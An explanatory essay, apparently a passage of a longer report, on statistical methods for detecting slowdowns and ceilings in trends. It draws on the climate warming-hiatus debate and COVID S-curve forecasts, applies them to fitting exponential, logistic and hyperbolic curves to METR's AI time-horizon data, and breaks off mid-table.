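The warming trend since 1951 was 0.12 °C per decade. Warming was slightly faster than that over the 15 years starting in 1996, but less than half that rate over the 15 years starting in 1998. The uncertainty interval for the later period includes both zero and 0.12, so the data from that period alone were consistent both with warming having stopped and with it continuing at the long-term rate.

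### What changepoint tests found

Cahill, Rahmstorf and Parnell (2015), in *Change points of global temperature*, fitted joined straight lines to four temperature records and estimated the dates of the bends from the data. They found that three bends, in about 1912, 1940 and 1970, described each record best. Attempts to fit a fourth bend failed, and forcing one in 1998 or 2001 barely changed the fit.

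Cahill and colleagues also checked whether their test could have detected a pause. They generated 100 artificial versions of the years from 1998 to 2014 with no warming, attached each to the real data up to 1998, and repeated the analysis. The method found the extra bend 92% of the time. This is good evidence against a complete stop, but warming could still have slowed. If the method behaves like an ordinary test at the 5% level, a 92% chance of detecting a complete stop implies only about a 40% chance of detecting a halving of the warming rate. They wrote that the terms "hiatus" and "pause" had no statistical justification. Their simulation supports this, but it gives much less support to the broader claim that there was no slowdown.

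Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues (2016) argued in *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* that the slowdown was real. They objected to studies that compared recent warming with the period from 1950 to 1999, because temperatures hardly rose between the 1950s and the 1970s. Including those decades lowers the baseline warming rate and hides a later slowdown. They preferred a baseline of 1972 to 2001, when the warming influence of human activity grew fairly steadily, and found that warming from 2001 to 2014 was "significantly smaller" than in that period. They thought analysts should choose start and end dates based on an understanding of the physical causes.

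A physical reason for a date is better than none, but it doesn't undo the selection if people noticed the slow period first. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, measured how much this matters. They simulated 10,000 series with the steady warming and year-to-year noise of 1972–2000, and counted how many contained a 14-year period with a trend as low as that of 2001–2014. The chance of such a low trend was:

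| Temperature record | In one period picked at random | Somewhere in 43 years |
|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT4 | under 2% | 31% |
| GISTEMP | under 10% | 73% |

The HadCRUT4 temperature record leaves out much of the fast-warming Arctic, which makes its slowdown look more pronounced. Almost a third of simulated histories with steady warming contain a period at least as slow as 2001–2014 in HadCRUT4, even though a test that treated those years as a random period would call the slowdown clearly significant. For 2000–2012 in GISTEMP, the share was 96%, so it would have been surprising not to see such a slow period.

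Rahmstorf and colleagues found a second mistake in earlier comparisons. Many analysts had fitted separate lines before and after 2001 and compared the slopes without counting the jump between the lines as an extra parameter. A Chow test, which checks for a change in level and slope together, gave p-values of 0.06 for HadCRUT4 and 0.30 for another record. Both are above 0.05, even before correcting for the choice of date. The evidence for a change was weaker still when the lines had to meet.

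For capability data, analysts can adapt the simulation they use for break tests. They find the slowest stretch of the chosen length in each artificial series and compare the real stretch with these slowest stretches. If several benchmarks were available, the simulation has to include the choice among them too.

### The defenders' reply

The argument had already begun on blogs in 2016, when Fyfe answered an earlier version of the statistical criticism on behalf of the same group in *Slowdown discussion*. Fyfe called statistical significance "of relatively minor importance". Measured warming had been slower than before, and slower than scientists had expected from climate models. The IPCC's *Observed Changes and their Causes* reports that 111 of 114 model simulations warmed faster than the real world between 1998 and 2012. Researchers had learned a great deal about how the Pacific affects global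 temperature by trying to explain the difference.

The best argument in the reply is an experiment. Researchers ran a climate model ten times with sea temperatures in the eastern tropical Pacific set to their observed values, which produced a slowdown after 2001 with a known physical cause. When Fyfe's group tested each run for a change of slope in 2001, only two of the ten were significant. The test's power to detect this known slowdown was therefore about 20% (the 95% Wilson interval is 6% to 51%). A non-significant result in the real data would be expected even if the slowdown was genuine.

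Rahmstorf replied in the comments that the group had originally claimed a significant slowdown, and asked whether they would have called significance unimportant if they had found it. His criticism is fair, because low power explains why a test might miss a slowdown but doesn't make a non-significant result evidence of one.

Part of the disagreement was about the meaning of "slowdown". Fyfe's group meant that temperatures had risen more slowly for about a decade, probably because of natural variation. Rahmstorf's group meant a change in the underlying trend. Both groups can be right. AI could have a similar episode if, for example, a delay in new data centres held back releases for a year. The measured rate would really be lower, but it would still be unclear whether progress had slowed in any lasting sense.

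### A change that the tests missed at first

Rahmstorf and colleagues also checked whether warming had sped up, because 2014, 2015 and 2016 had each set a new heat record. They found no evidence that it had, but said later data might show that warming had accelerated around 2014.

In *Global warming has accelerated significantly*, Foster and Rahmstorf (2026) used later data and found a statistically significant increase in the rate of warming. Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says* dates the change to about the time of those three records. So the 2017 test probably missed a real change that was only two or three years old.

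Detecting faster warming took more than waiting. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) applied changepoint models to data up to 2023 and found little evidence of a recent speed-up. According to Carbon Brief, Foster and Rahmstorf used the same statistical method but first removed the estimated effects of known natural factors from the temperatures. Foster said that scientists had already agreed warming was faster, but "we couldn't prove that statistically." Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, remains less sure that warming has accelerated, according to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

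Removing known noise reduces the scatter, which shortens the detection time in the formula. This is harder for AI than for climate, because climate scientists have independent measurements of El Niño, while outsiders seldom know how large a model is or how much computing power its developer used. An earlier version of Beaulieu's paper, *Is a Recent Surge in Global Warming Detectable?*, estimated how large a change in the trend would have to be before the test could detect it, and outsiders can at least do the same for AI. An analyst who reports "no significant slowdown" after six months with four records a year should add that the test had only about a 55% chance of detecting a halving of the rate of progress, even if the old trend and the date of the change were known exactly.

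## Why a logistic curve cannot be told from an exponential before its inflection

Progress can slow without approaching a ceiling. People who expect a ceiling usually have in mind a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that starts almost exponentially and later levels off. The curve is steepest at its *inflection point*, halfway to the ceiling. Before that point, data as noisy as AI capability scores are seldom enough to distinguish it from an exponential.

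### How the two curves are related

The logistic curve is

*L* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*L* is the value at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the date of the inflection and *r* is the initial growth rate. Long before *t*₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters and the curve is approximately

*E* = *K* × e^(−*r* *t*₀) × e^(*r* *t*)

Well before its inflection at time *t*₀, a logistic curve with ceiling *K* and growth rate *r* is nearly an exponential with the same growth rate and a starting value of *K* × e^(−*r* *t*₀). We can estimate the growth rate and starting value from early data, but not *K* and *t*₀ separately, because many pairs of *K* and *t*₀ give the same starting value. For example, if the doubling time is four months, doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection four months later gives nearly the same early curve.

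The gap between the curves has a simple exact form. Dividing one formula by the other gives

*L* / *E* = 1 − *L* / *K*

The logistic lies below its matching exponential by the fraction *L*/*K*, the share of the ceiling it has already reached. It is 1% below the exponential at 1% of the ceiling, 10% below at 10%, and 50% below at the inflection.

A logistic curve's proportional growth rate is *r*(1 − *L*/*K*), where *L* is the current level, *K* is the ceiling, and *r* is the growth rate when *L* is far below *K*. By the inflection, this rate has halved. The decline is hard to see on a linear scale because the number of hours gained per month keeps rising until the inflection. On a logarithmic scale the curve bends from the start, but very little at first.

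### Three futures from one starting point

Suppose a time horizon starts at 1 hour and initially doubles every four months. The table shows its value in hours for two ceilings and for no ceiling:

| Months | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 18 | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| 24 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 30 | 65 | 153 | 181 |
| 36 | 84 | 339 | 512 |

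After a year, the three values are within 7% of each other. After two years, the curve with the 100-hour ceiling is less than three months from its inflection. Its doubling time has already lengthened from 4 months to 6.6, but it is only a factor of 1.6 below the exponential. The curve with the 1,000-hour ceiling is 6% below the exponential.

If the 95% interval for each measurement extends a factor of 2 in each direction, roughly as METR's does for GPT-5, then a reading of 39 hours has an interval from 20 to 79 hours. That interval contains the values on both of the other curves.

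The bend is hard to detect even with measurements from many models. An exponential fitted to the 100-hour curve over the first 24 months can match most of the bend by growing slightly more slowly, doubling every 4.5 months instead of every 4. The two curves then typically differ by only 6 or 7%. With a new model every two months, the analyst has 13 measurements by month 24, and a test for the bend has about 10% power.

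To reach 80% power by that date, the analyst would need more than 300 models, or 13 measurements each accurate to within 17% instead of a factor of 2. With one model every two months and errors of a factor of 2, the test does not reach 80% power until month 36, more than nine months after the inflection, when the horizon is already at 84% of its ceiling. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the errors are independent and that the analyst knows the exact shape of the bend in advance.

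### A ceiling with no upper limit

Analysts compute a *profile likelihood* to find which ceilings are compatible with the data. *Driving the Model to Its Limit* describes this method for models of this kind. Analysts fix the ceiling at one value, find the growth rate and inflection date that fit best, and record the misfit (the sum of squared distances from the curve, each divided by that point's squared standard error). They repeat this for other ceilings. The 95% interval contains every ceiling whose misfit is within 3.84 of the lowest.

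Suppose the 13 measurements fell exactly on the curve with the 100-hour ceiling. The misfit would be zero for that ceiling and only 0.41 for no ceiling, so the interval would include every ceiling above 100 hours. *An in-silico analysis of experimental designs to study ventricular function* calls a parameter "practically non-identifiable" when its profile is flat on one side like this. More data may solve the problem, but no amount of data of the same kind would if the profile were completely flat.

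The best estimate is also unstable. A logistic curve has three parameters, so three exact measurements determine it. If the measurements are the values on the 100-hour curve at 0, 12 and 24 months, they give the right ceiling. Changing only the last one has these effects:

| Error in the last measurement | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|
| 10% too low | 73 hours |
| None | 100 hours |
| 10% too high | 144 hours |
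| 20% too high | 226 hours |
| 30% too high | 442 hours |
| 40% too high | about 2,500 hours |
| 43% too high or more | no ceiling |

Before the inflection, estimates of a logistic curve's ceiling are unstable, which is one reason METR does not fit such a curve to its time horizons. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (Sharp, Browning and colleagues, 2021) gives derivatives for the logistic that show how this sensitivity depends on the stage of growth. If the growth rate and starting value are known, a 1% error in the current value *L* shifts the estimated ceiling *K* by about *K*/*L* per cent, or about 10% when the current value is a tenth of the ceiling.

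A finite ceiling from fitting software is weak evidence of a real one, because the software nearly always returns some number. If growth is truly exponential, random errors will still make the series bend downward about half the time, and each of those series will yield a finite ceiling. Conversely, 13 measurements from the curve with the 100-hour ceiling will bend upward about a quarter of the time.

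### The logistic is the easy case

All this assumes that growth is logistic, so that it slows slightly from the start. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) construct a family of S-curves that instead stay exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and slow down only after that. These curves are identical below half the lowest ceiling being considered, so even infinitely many perfect measurements there could not show which ceiling is right.

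They also simulate two epidemics, each in a population of two groups. The two simulations use quite different levels of immunity and incubation periods, yet the case counts match for 18 days and then diverge sharply. Early data on the spread of a new technology can also fail to show where adoption will level off, because they come only from early adopters, who may behave differently from later ones. Something similar could happen in AI if progress so far came mainly from tasks with checkable answers and further progress depended on other kinds of work.

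An analyst who fits a logistic to data from before the inflection will still get an estimate of the ceiling, perhaps with a narrow interval, but that precision comes from the assumed formula rather than the data. Sandberg and colleagues call this "spurious certainty".

### Epidemic forecasts in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic was a large test of S-curve forecasting, since the total number of cases in an outbreak often follows an S-curve and the outcome was known within weeks or months. Tátrai and Várallyay (2020), in *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, fitted curves to case counts from around the world up to 27 March. To learn when to trust the results, they repeated the fit for Chinese provinces where the outbreak had ended, using only the first 10 days of data, then the first 11, and so on. With about 10 days of data, the estimated final totals were usually 10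 to 50 times too high. The estimates generally converged on the right value as the next 10 to 20 days of data were added.

From this they derived the rule that a forecast becomes reliable once the estimated final total is less than three times the current count. For Brazil, they estimated a final total of 5,288 cases, 1.55 times the count at the time, and expected the outbreak to be 95% complete by 6 April. Their rule put this forecast in the most reliable class. By July, Duan, Wu and colleagues (2020) were forecasting about 2.5 million cases for Brazil, with a range of 1.1 to 4.3 million, in *Predication of Inflection Point and Outbreak Size of COVID-19 in New Epicentres*. They had tried to stabilize the estimate by using the shape of the curve from countries at a later stage of the outbreak. Brazil's case count passed the top of their range in September.

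Their forecast for India was also about 2.5 million, compared with 16,493 in March. (Tátrai and Várallyay had marked that one as unreliable.) A rule learned from Chinese provinces under strict lockdown did not work for countries with different policies and several waves of infection.

The table of March forecasts gives estimated final totals between 950 and 1,000 for more than 20 countries and territories that had between 5 and 90 cases each. Fiji had 5 cases and an estimate of 970, while Nova Scotia had 90 cases and an estimate of 995. Most likely, the software started its search near 1,000 and the data barely shifted the estimate.

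Alberti and Faranda (2020), in *On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths*, measured the instability by assuming that the last data point could be wrong by 30% in either direction. For China, the resulting range was wide when they used only the first week of data and narrowest when they used 30 days, which extended past the peak in new infections. The largest gap between the fitted and observed distributions was 0.75 for the first week, 0.50 for the first two weeks and 0.10 for the 30 days. Only the last was below the threshold of 0.23 for an acceptable fit. In Lombardy, the Italian region with the first large outbreak, even the 30-day fit did not predict the following days well.

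Spain's epidemic shows that the same data can be compatible with very different futures. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of infection and confinement to the number of active cases up to 29 March. Growth had visibly slowed by then, but the model gave only a 26% chance that the existing lockdown would produce a peak at all. Its 95% range ran from a flattening curve to exponential growth. The peak came around 18 April, but Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the peak doesn't prove the forecast wrong. The range of possible futures also stayed wide when Castro and colleagues replaced the real counts with error-free artificial data.

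In their model, growth slows when confinement begins, whether or not the measures are strong enough to stop the epidemic. If the measures are too weak, the curve bends for a while and then settles into a slower exponential. A similar bend on a capability chart could mark either the approach to a ceiling or a permanent change to a longer doubling time.

Some S-curve forecasts directly influenced policy. In late March, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington projected 81,114 deaths in the United States over four months, with a 95% interval from 38,242 to 162,106. *Projecting the course of COVID-19 in Turkey* explains that IHME fitted cumulative deaths with the scaled integral of a bell curve, which looks much like a logistic. This curve is symmetric, so forecasting with it means assuming that daily deaths will fall as quickly as they rose. In May,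 IHME combined this method with a model of disease transmission and raised its projection to 134,475 deaths through early August.

The revised total was still inside the original interval, but the daily forecasts for individual states did much worse. *Learning as We Go* (2020) found that between 51% and 76% of states had daily death counts outside the first model's 95% prediction intervals, compared with an expected rate of about 5%.

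### Which way the errors go

Researchers agree that early estimates of a ceiling are poor, but they disagree about whether the estimates tend to be too low or too high. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) concluded from 22 years of fitting such curves that all fitting programs are generally biased toward a low ceiling. To compensate, Modis fits each series several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. Modis replied to critics that this error was within the expected range.

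Marketing researchers found the same bias in forecasts of how many people will eventually adopt a new product. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* examined twelve innovations and found that when the number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated market size rose by about 5%. This estimate was often close to the latest observed number of adopters. In simulations under realistic conditions, the estimates could be 20% too low even when the fitted formula was correct.

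Sandberg and colleagues observed that early fits tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level, which puts the inflection at about the present. In their simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection date moved later along with the forecast date until the real inflection arrived. Forecasts of the peak in world oil production show a similar pattern. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert put the peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept predicting that it was near while production continued to rise. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect growth to slow abruptly.

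The early estimates for the Chinese provinces had the opposite error, with ceilings that were far too high. This may be partly because Tátrai and Várallyay used a curve that at first grows as a power of time rather than exponentially. When the likelihood is nearly flat, the estimate depends heavily on the formula, the weights and the starting values, so different methods can err in different directions. An analyst therefore can't correct an early estimate for AI by raising it by a standard amount.

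### What can identify a ceiling

Outside knowledge of the ceiling helps most. If *K* is known, the analyst can plot

ln( *L* / (*K* − *L*) ) = *r*(*t* − *t*₀)

which is a straight line that crosses zero at the inflection. Two unknowns remain instead of three, and early data can estimate both. An epidemic can't infect more people than the population contains, which at least gives an upper bound. Nobody knows of a comparable bound for time horizons. An analyst who assumes a ceiling of 1,000 hours can calculate an inflection date, but the date will be only as good as the assumption.

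Knowing another parameter, such as the growth rate, helps less than it may seem when estimating a logistic curve's ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy measurements from a curve with a ceiling of 1, all from before the inflection, and did this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. They present this as a clear improvement, but the estimates also became more scattered, with the standard deviation rising from 0.14 to 0.19. The typical error of a single estimate was therefore about the same, at 0.18 with the growth rate unknown and 0.19 with it known. The test also favoured accurate estimates in both cases, because their prior for the ceiling was uniform from 0 to 2 and so centred on the true value.

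Information about when growth will slow can come from outside the series. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* studied the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016. The case counts alone gave a stable estimate of the final total only when they extended slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes spread Zika, and their numbers drop sharply from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before then. Fixing a plausible date for the turning point made the estimate converge sooner.

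For AI, the nearest equivalent is data on inputs such as computing power. Chip deliveries and data centre construction can be measured without testing capabilities, so they provide separate evidence about when growth might slow. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power has lengthened the time horizon by the same factor. If a shortage of electricity then halved the growth rate of computing power, the analyst could predict slower growth in the horizon before it appeared in any test score. The shortage would be evidence for a slowdown but not for a ceiling, and the prediction would fail if better algorithms made up for the missing computing power.

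Without such information, the analyst needs data from after the inflection. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* reanalysed the 2003 outbreak of SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease, in the Toronto area. Its method could detect the outbreak's three turning points only 5 to 10 days after they happened. The last turning point came on 24 May. With data up to 25 May, the estimated final number of cases in that wave was 223. The estimate rose to 271 with data up to 29 May, then settled at 249 by 6 June. The interval for the first estimate, 200 to 247, narrowly excluded 249.

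Modis and a colleague fitted tens of thousands of simulated curves to find out how much data is needed to estimate an S-curve's ceiling. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to about 10%, the estimated ceiling should be within 20% of the truth with at least 90% confidence. METR's time horizons are far less accurate than this requires. The rule also applies only if growth is logistic, and Modis warns that forecasters need a reason to expect this, such as competition for a limited resource.

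Sharp and colleagues list the general remedies for inadequate data: more observations, more accurate ones, or existing knowledge about the parameters. Timing matters as well as the number of observations. In simulated data on coral reef regrowth, they kept the total at 30 observations and changed only the dates. The confidence region for the growth rate and the ceiling was extremely wide without the latest date and much smaller with it.

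### Why a test with a maximum score always bends

Benchmark scores certainly have a ceiling, because they can't exceed 100%. In the equation behind the ECI, a model's score is a logistic function of its capability, so if capability rises at a constant rate, the score follows a logistic curve over time and approaches 100%.

Suppose capability rises by 0.55 units a year, the trend that Ho and colleagues found, and the benchmark has a slope of 3. The frontier score, measured once a year, could be 16%, 50%, 84%, 96% and 99%. The annual gains are 34, 34, 12 and 3 points, although capability improves by the same amount each year. If capability had started improving twice as fast when the score reached 50%, the next two scores would have been 96% and 99.9%, so the score would have risen by less than 4 points in the second year of the speed-up.

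Converting each score *p* to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) turns the series back into a straight line if the maximum score is 100%. But the true maximum may be lower, because some benchmarks contain questions with wrong answer keys or tasks that no correct solution can pass. If a tenth of the questions are faulty, the five scores become 14%, 45%, 76%, 87% and 89%. An analyst who converts them assuming a maximum of 100% gets annual gains of 1.6, 1.3, 0.8 and 0.2 units, when the real gain was 1.65 every year, so most of the artificial slowdown remains.

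## Comparing curve shapes on real capability data

Early data rarely reveal a ceiling, but several analysts have fitted competing curves to METR's time horizons and to the ECI. One found that growth had already passed its inflection point, and another found that it was heading for infinity. Both results came largely from how the analysts measured the curves' errors.

### What a fair comparison needs

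A fair comparison fits and scores every curve on the same error scale. If an analyst fits one curve by minimising errors in minutes and another by minimising errors in the logarithm of minutes, comparing their errors in minutes will favour the first curve, because only that curve was fitted to minimise those errors.

The comparison also has to account for how flexible each curve is. Suppose five models, released at equal intervals, score 130, 134, 137, 142 and 145. A straight line fitted to these scores misses them by up to 0.6 points and predicts 149 for the next model. A fourth-degree polynomial, which has five adjustable numbers, passes through all five scores exactly but predicts 135. AIC and BIC penalise a curve for each adjustable number it has.

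In *cross-validation*, the analyst hides part of the data, fits each curve to the rest, and measures how well it predicts the hidden part. The leave-one-out version hides each data point in turn, while the five-fold version splits the data into five parts and hides each part in turn.

The results of cross-validation depend on which data the analyst holds out. Nguyen and Fithian used five-fold cross-validation to compare ways of estimating time horizons. Their statistical models never use release dates, so the results concern only the horizon estimates. Nguyen and Fithian say that they do not challenge the exponential trend. Holding out one AI model from the middle of a trend is also an easy test, because almost any smooth curve can fill the gap between its neighbours.

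To choose a curve for forecasting, the analyst needs *expanding-window* cross-validation. The analyst fits each curve to the earliest AI models only, predicts the later ones and records the errors, then adds the next model to the fitting data and repeats until no later models remain to predict. The curve with the smallest average error would have given the most accurate forecasts.

### A sigmoid through fifteen models

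In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani challenged METR's exponential trend in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a sigmoid (here, a logistic curve) to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. METR had also considered a sigmoid in its original paper, but found an inflection point far in the future.

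The sigmoid appeared to fit much better than METR's exponential. Its mean squared error was 27 squared minutes, compared with 340 for the exponential. These correspond to typical misses of 5 and 18 minutes.

A logistic curve is at half its maximum on its inflection date, so that date also gives the ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists horizons of 92 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, from July. These put the curve at about 103 minutes on the inflection date, so the ceiling is about 205 minutes, or 3.4 hours. A logistic with this ceiling and inflection date reproduces the published error of 27.

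### Minutes or doublings

Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, whereas METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. A 20% error is 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 162 minutes, and about one minute for GPT-4, which has a horizon of 5.4 minutes. METR's method gives these two errors equal weight, while Ge and colleagues' method gives the newer model's error 900 times as much weight.

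Recalculating both curves from METR's horizons shows the effect on two of the models:

| Model and measured horizon | Curve | Fitted horizon | Miss in minutes | Miss in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 5.4 min | Exponential | 4.4 min | 1 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4, 5.4 min | Sigmoid | 0.35 min | 5 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5, 137 min | Exponential | 91 min | 46 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5, 137 min | Sigmoid | 127 min | 10 | 0.1 |

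The sigmoid puts GPT-4's horizon at about 20 seconds and GPT-2's at less than a thousandth of a second. These values are absurd, but they add almost nothing to the sigmoid's squared error when horizons are measured in minutes. About 96% of the exponential's squared error comes from the four newest models, whose horizons it underestimates.

If we fit the exponential in minutes as well, its doubling time shortens from about 200 days to 173, and its mean squared error drops from 340 to about 85. So about four fifths of the published gap between the curves came from fitting them by different criteria.

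The sigmoid still fits better on this scale, by 27 to 85. Its one extra parameter isn't enough to explain the difference, since AIC with the small-sample correction favours it by more than 700 to 1. However, this calculation wrongly assumes that errors are about the same size in minutes for every model. METR's 95% interval is about 5 minutes wide for GPT-4 and about 6 hours wide for GPT-5, yet each spans about two doublings. The errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, so the logarithmic scale is the better choice. On that scale the 15 points bend slightly *upward*, so the best-fitting logistic has no finite ceiling and is an exponential.

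METR reported an R² of 0.98 for its exponential fit, but this is weaker support than it looks. R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, and the total variation is large because the horizons range from seconds to hours. A curve can therefore place each of the four newest models 0.3 to 0.6 doublings too low and still reach 0.98.

On its time-horizon page, METR reports that for models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fits much better than a hyperbola or a straight line in hours. METR considers a logistic a poor fit because it has seen no evidence of growth slowing, and adds that estimates of a logistic's ceiling are unstable when they are based on the early part of the curve.

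"No evidence" was a little strong for late 2025. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to o3 in April 2025, the horizon doubled about every 130 days. From o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, it grew at a rate of one doubling every 266 days. Someone reading the chart then had some reason to suspect a slowdown, even on a logarithmic scale. But the whole gain since o3 was 0.8 doublings, which is less than the 1.4-doubling width of METR's interval for o3 alone.

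### Separate curves for base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues did not rest their case on the sigmoid alone. They also proposed an explanation, in which the arrival of reasoning kept growth going after the underlying language models had begun to level off. Their formula for the horizon of a model released on date *d* is

*h* = *γ*₁ × *b*(*d*) × (1 + *γ*₂ × *r*(*d*))

where *b* is the ability of the base model and *r* is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models that don't reason. Each follows its own S-curve, and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set their sizes. The two parts multiply because, on this view, reasoning makes a good base model much better but is useless without one. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Unless another breakthrough followed, progress would level off.

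They proved that a simpler version, the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points, grows exponentially before the first inflection and levels off after the last. In between, it keeps growing, but each inflection lowers the rate. The logarithm of such a product always bends downward, so this version can't produce a speed-up like the one in METR's data after 2024. The fitted formula can, because it adds 1 to the reasoning term, which lets reasoning go from negligible to dominant.

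They tried the formula with other shapes for the two parts. The mean squared errors, again in squared minutes, were:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Two parts, each a sigmoid | 204 |
| Two parts, each a flexible spline | 512 |
| Two parts, each an exponential | 2,875 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Single sigmoid | 27 |

Ge and colleagues read the first three rows as a sign that the parts are more likely to follow sigmoids than exponentials, but the errors in the table reflect the fitting methods as much as the shapes. The two-part exponential in the third row is the same as METR's exponential when *γ*₂ is zero, so its error could never be larger than METR's if both were fitted by the same criterion. It is eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part curves to the models' passes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons.

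Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that the comparison "is not fair", that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their formula has more parameters than METR's. They add that nobody has validated multiplying the two parts and that progress surely has more than two components. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and present a plateau as an alternative that the data support about as well.

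The later version, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still says that the inflection point has passed and that the aim is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. It also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts, which is reasonable. The paper's own curves were among the first that later data could test.

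### What the next models showed

METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, with a horizon of almost five hours. This first test of the sigmoid was available seven weeks before the date on the preprint. The table compares the sigmoid's predictions for three later models with those of two exponentials, one fitted to all 15 models and one to the ten released since 2024. All values are in hours.

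| Model | Sigmoid | Exponential since 2019 | Exponential since 2024 | Measured, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.7 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 4.8 (1.8 to 21) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.0 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 12 (5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3.1 | 3.5 | 7.2 | at least 16 (8.5 to 55) |

Opus 4.5, the first model after the analysis, landed well above the sigmoid, but its interval includes the sigmoid's prediction. This one result was therefore only suggestive evidence against the sigmoid, though Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* treats it as refuting the curve.

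Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence, since its whole interval lies above the 3.4-hour ceiling. But METR measured it on the larger task suite, and when METR (2026) moved to that suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at 5.3 hours, right at the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval. Mythos Preview is conclusive, because the lower end of its interval is 8.5 hours, far above the ceiling with or without the adjustment.

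The long-run exponential did no better than the sigmoid. It predicted slightly less for Opus 4.6, and even after the 55% adjustment, its predictions for the last two models fall below those models' intervals. The sigmoid's failure therefore doesn't support a doubling time of 200 days. After the adjustment, the predictions of the exponential since 2024 fall inside both intervals, though they are still on the low side.

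The two-part model's forecast was also too low. Ge and colleagues report that it stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about 3 July 2026, when that exponential is still below five hours. Mythos Preview had passed that level three months earlier. Growth did not visibly level off after the predicted inflection in June. In November, Kinniment and colleagues described capabilities relevant to AI research as still improving rapidly.

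Astral Codex Ten puts this sigmoid at the top of a list of S-curves that forecasters drew too early. The others are repeated predictions that solar installations were about to stop growing and United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to flatten. The list contains only failures, so we can't tell from it how often such forecasts come true. The same article mentions the airspeed record, which did level off, at about 3,500 km/h.

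Forecasters have also predicted upward bends too early. A commenter on tdo's post points out that a superexponential curve (one with ever shorter doubling times) in the scenario *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 42 minutes.

### The same mistake with a hyperbola

A 2025 dispute about a hyperbola depended on the same choice of error scale. A hyperbola rises ever faster and reaches infinity on a definite date, so some people read it as a forecast of a "singularity". An analyst fitted a hyperbola to METR's horizons directly and an exponential to their logarithms. The hyperbola appeared to fit much better, with a total squared error of 0.21 against 1.29 for the exponential.

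A critic then also fitted the exponential directly to the horizons, which reduced its error to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also did better when both curves were fitted to the logarithms. The first analyst accepted the correction. The same mismatch in fitting methods had made an exponential lose both to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity, and to a curve that levels off.

The critic also judged by eye that an S-curve and a double exponential, which soon grows much faster than an ordinary exponential, fitted about as well as the exponential. Correcting the error scale removed the evidence for a singularity but didn't show which curve was right.

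### Four ability curves in a Bayesian model

A reanalysis posted on LessWrong, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, avoids the mismatch by fitting every curve to the same task results with the same method. In its model, each AI has an ability and each task has a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task, with a random term added because tasks of equal length are not equally hard. The versions of the model differ only in the curve that ability follows over time.

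Ability here behaves like the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line in ability is exponential growth in hours, and a quadratic is faster than exponential. The saturating curve is an S-curve in *ability*, whereas Ge and colleagues' S-curve is in minutes. Theirs bends downward on a logarithmic chart from the start. An S-curve in ability first bends upward on such a chart and is almost straight around its inflection, so a long run of steady doublings could be its middle section.

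The reanalysis scored the curves by a form of leave-one-out cross-validation that adds up the log probability of each held-out result. The four totals differed by at most about 6 points, which the reanalysis treats as no real difference. This test is less demanding than an expanding-window test. If the held-out result is one model's performance on one task, the model's other results already indicate its ability, so the shape of the trend hardly affects the prediction.

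The forecasts are much further apart. These are the average dates, with 95% intervals, at which each curve reaches a 50% success rate on tasks of two lengths:

| Ability curve | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
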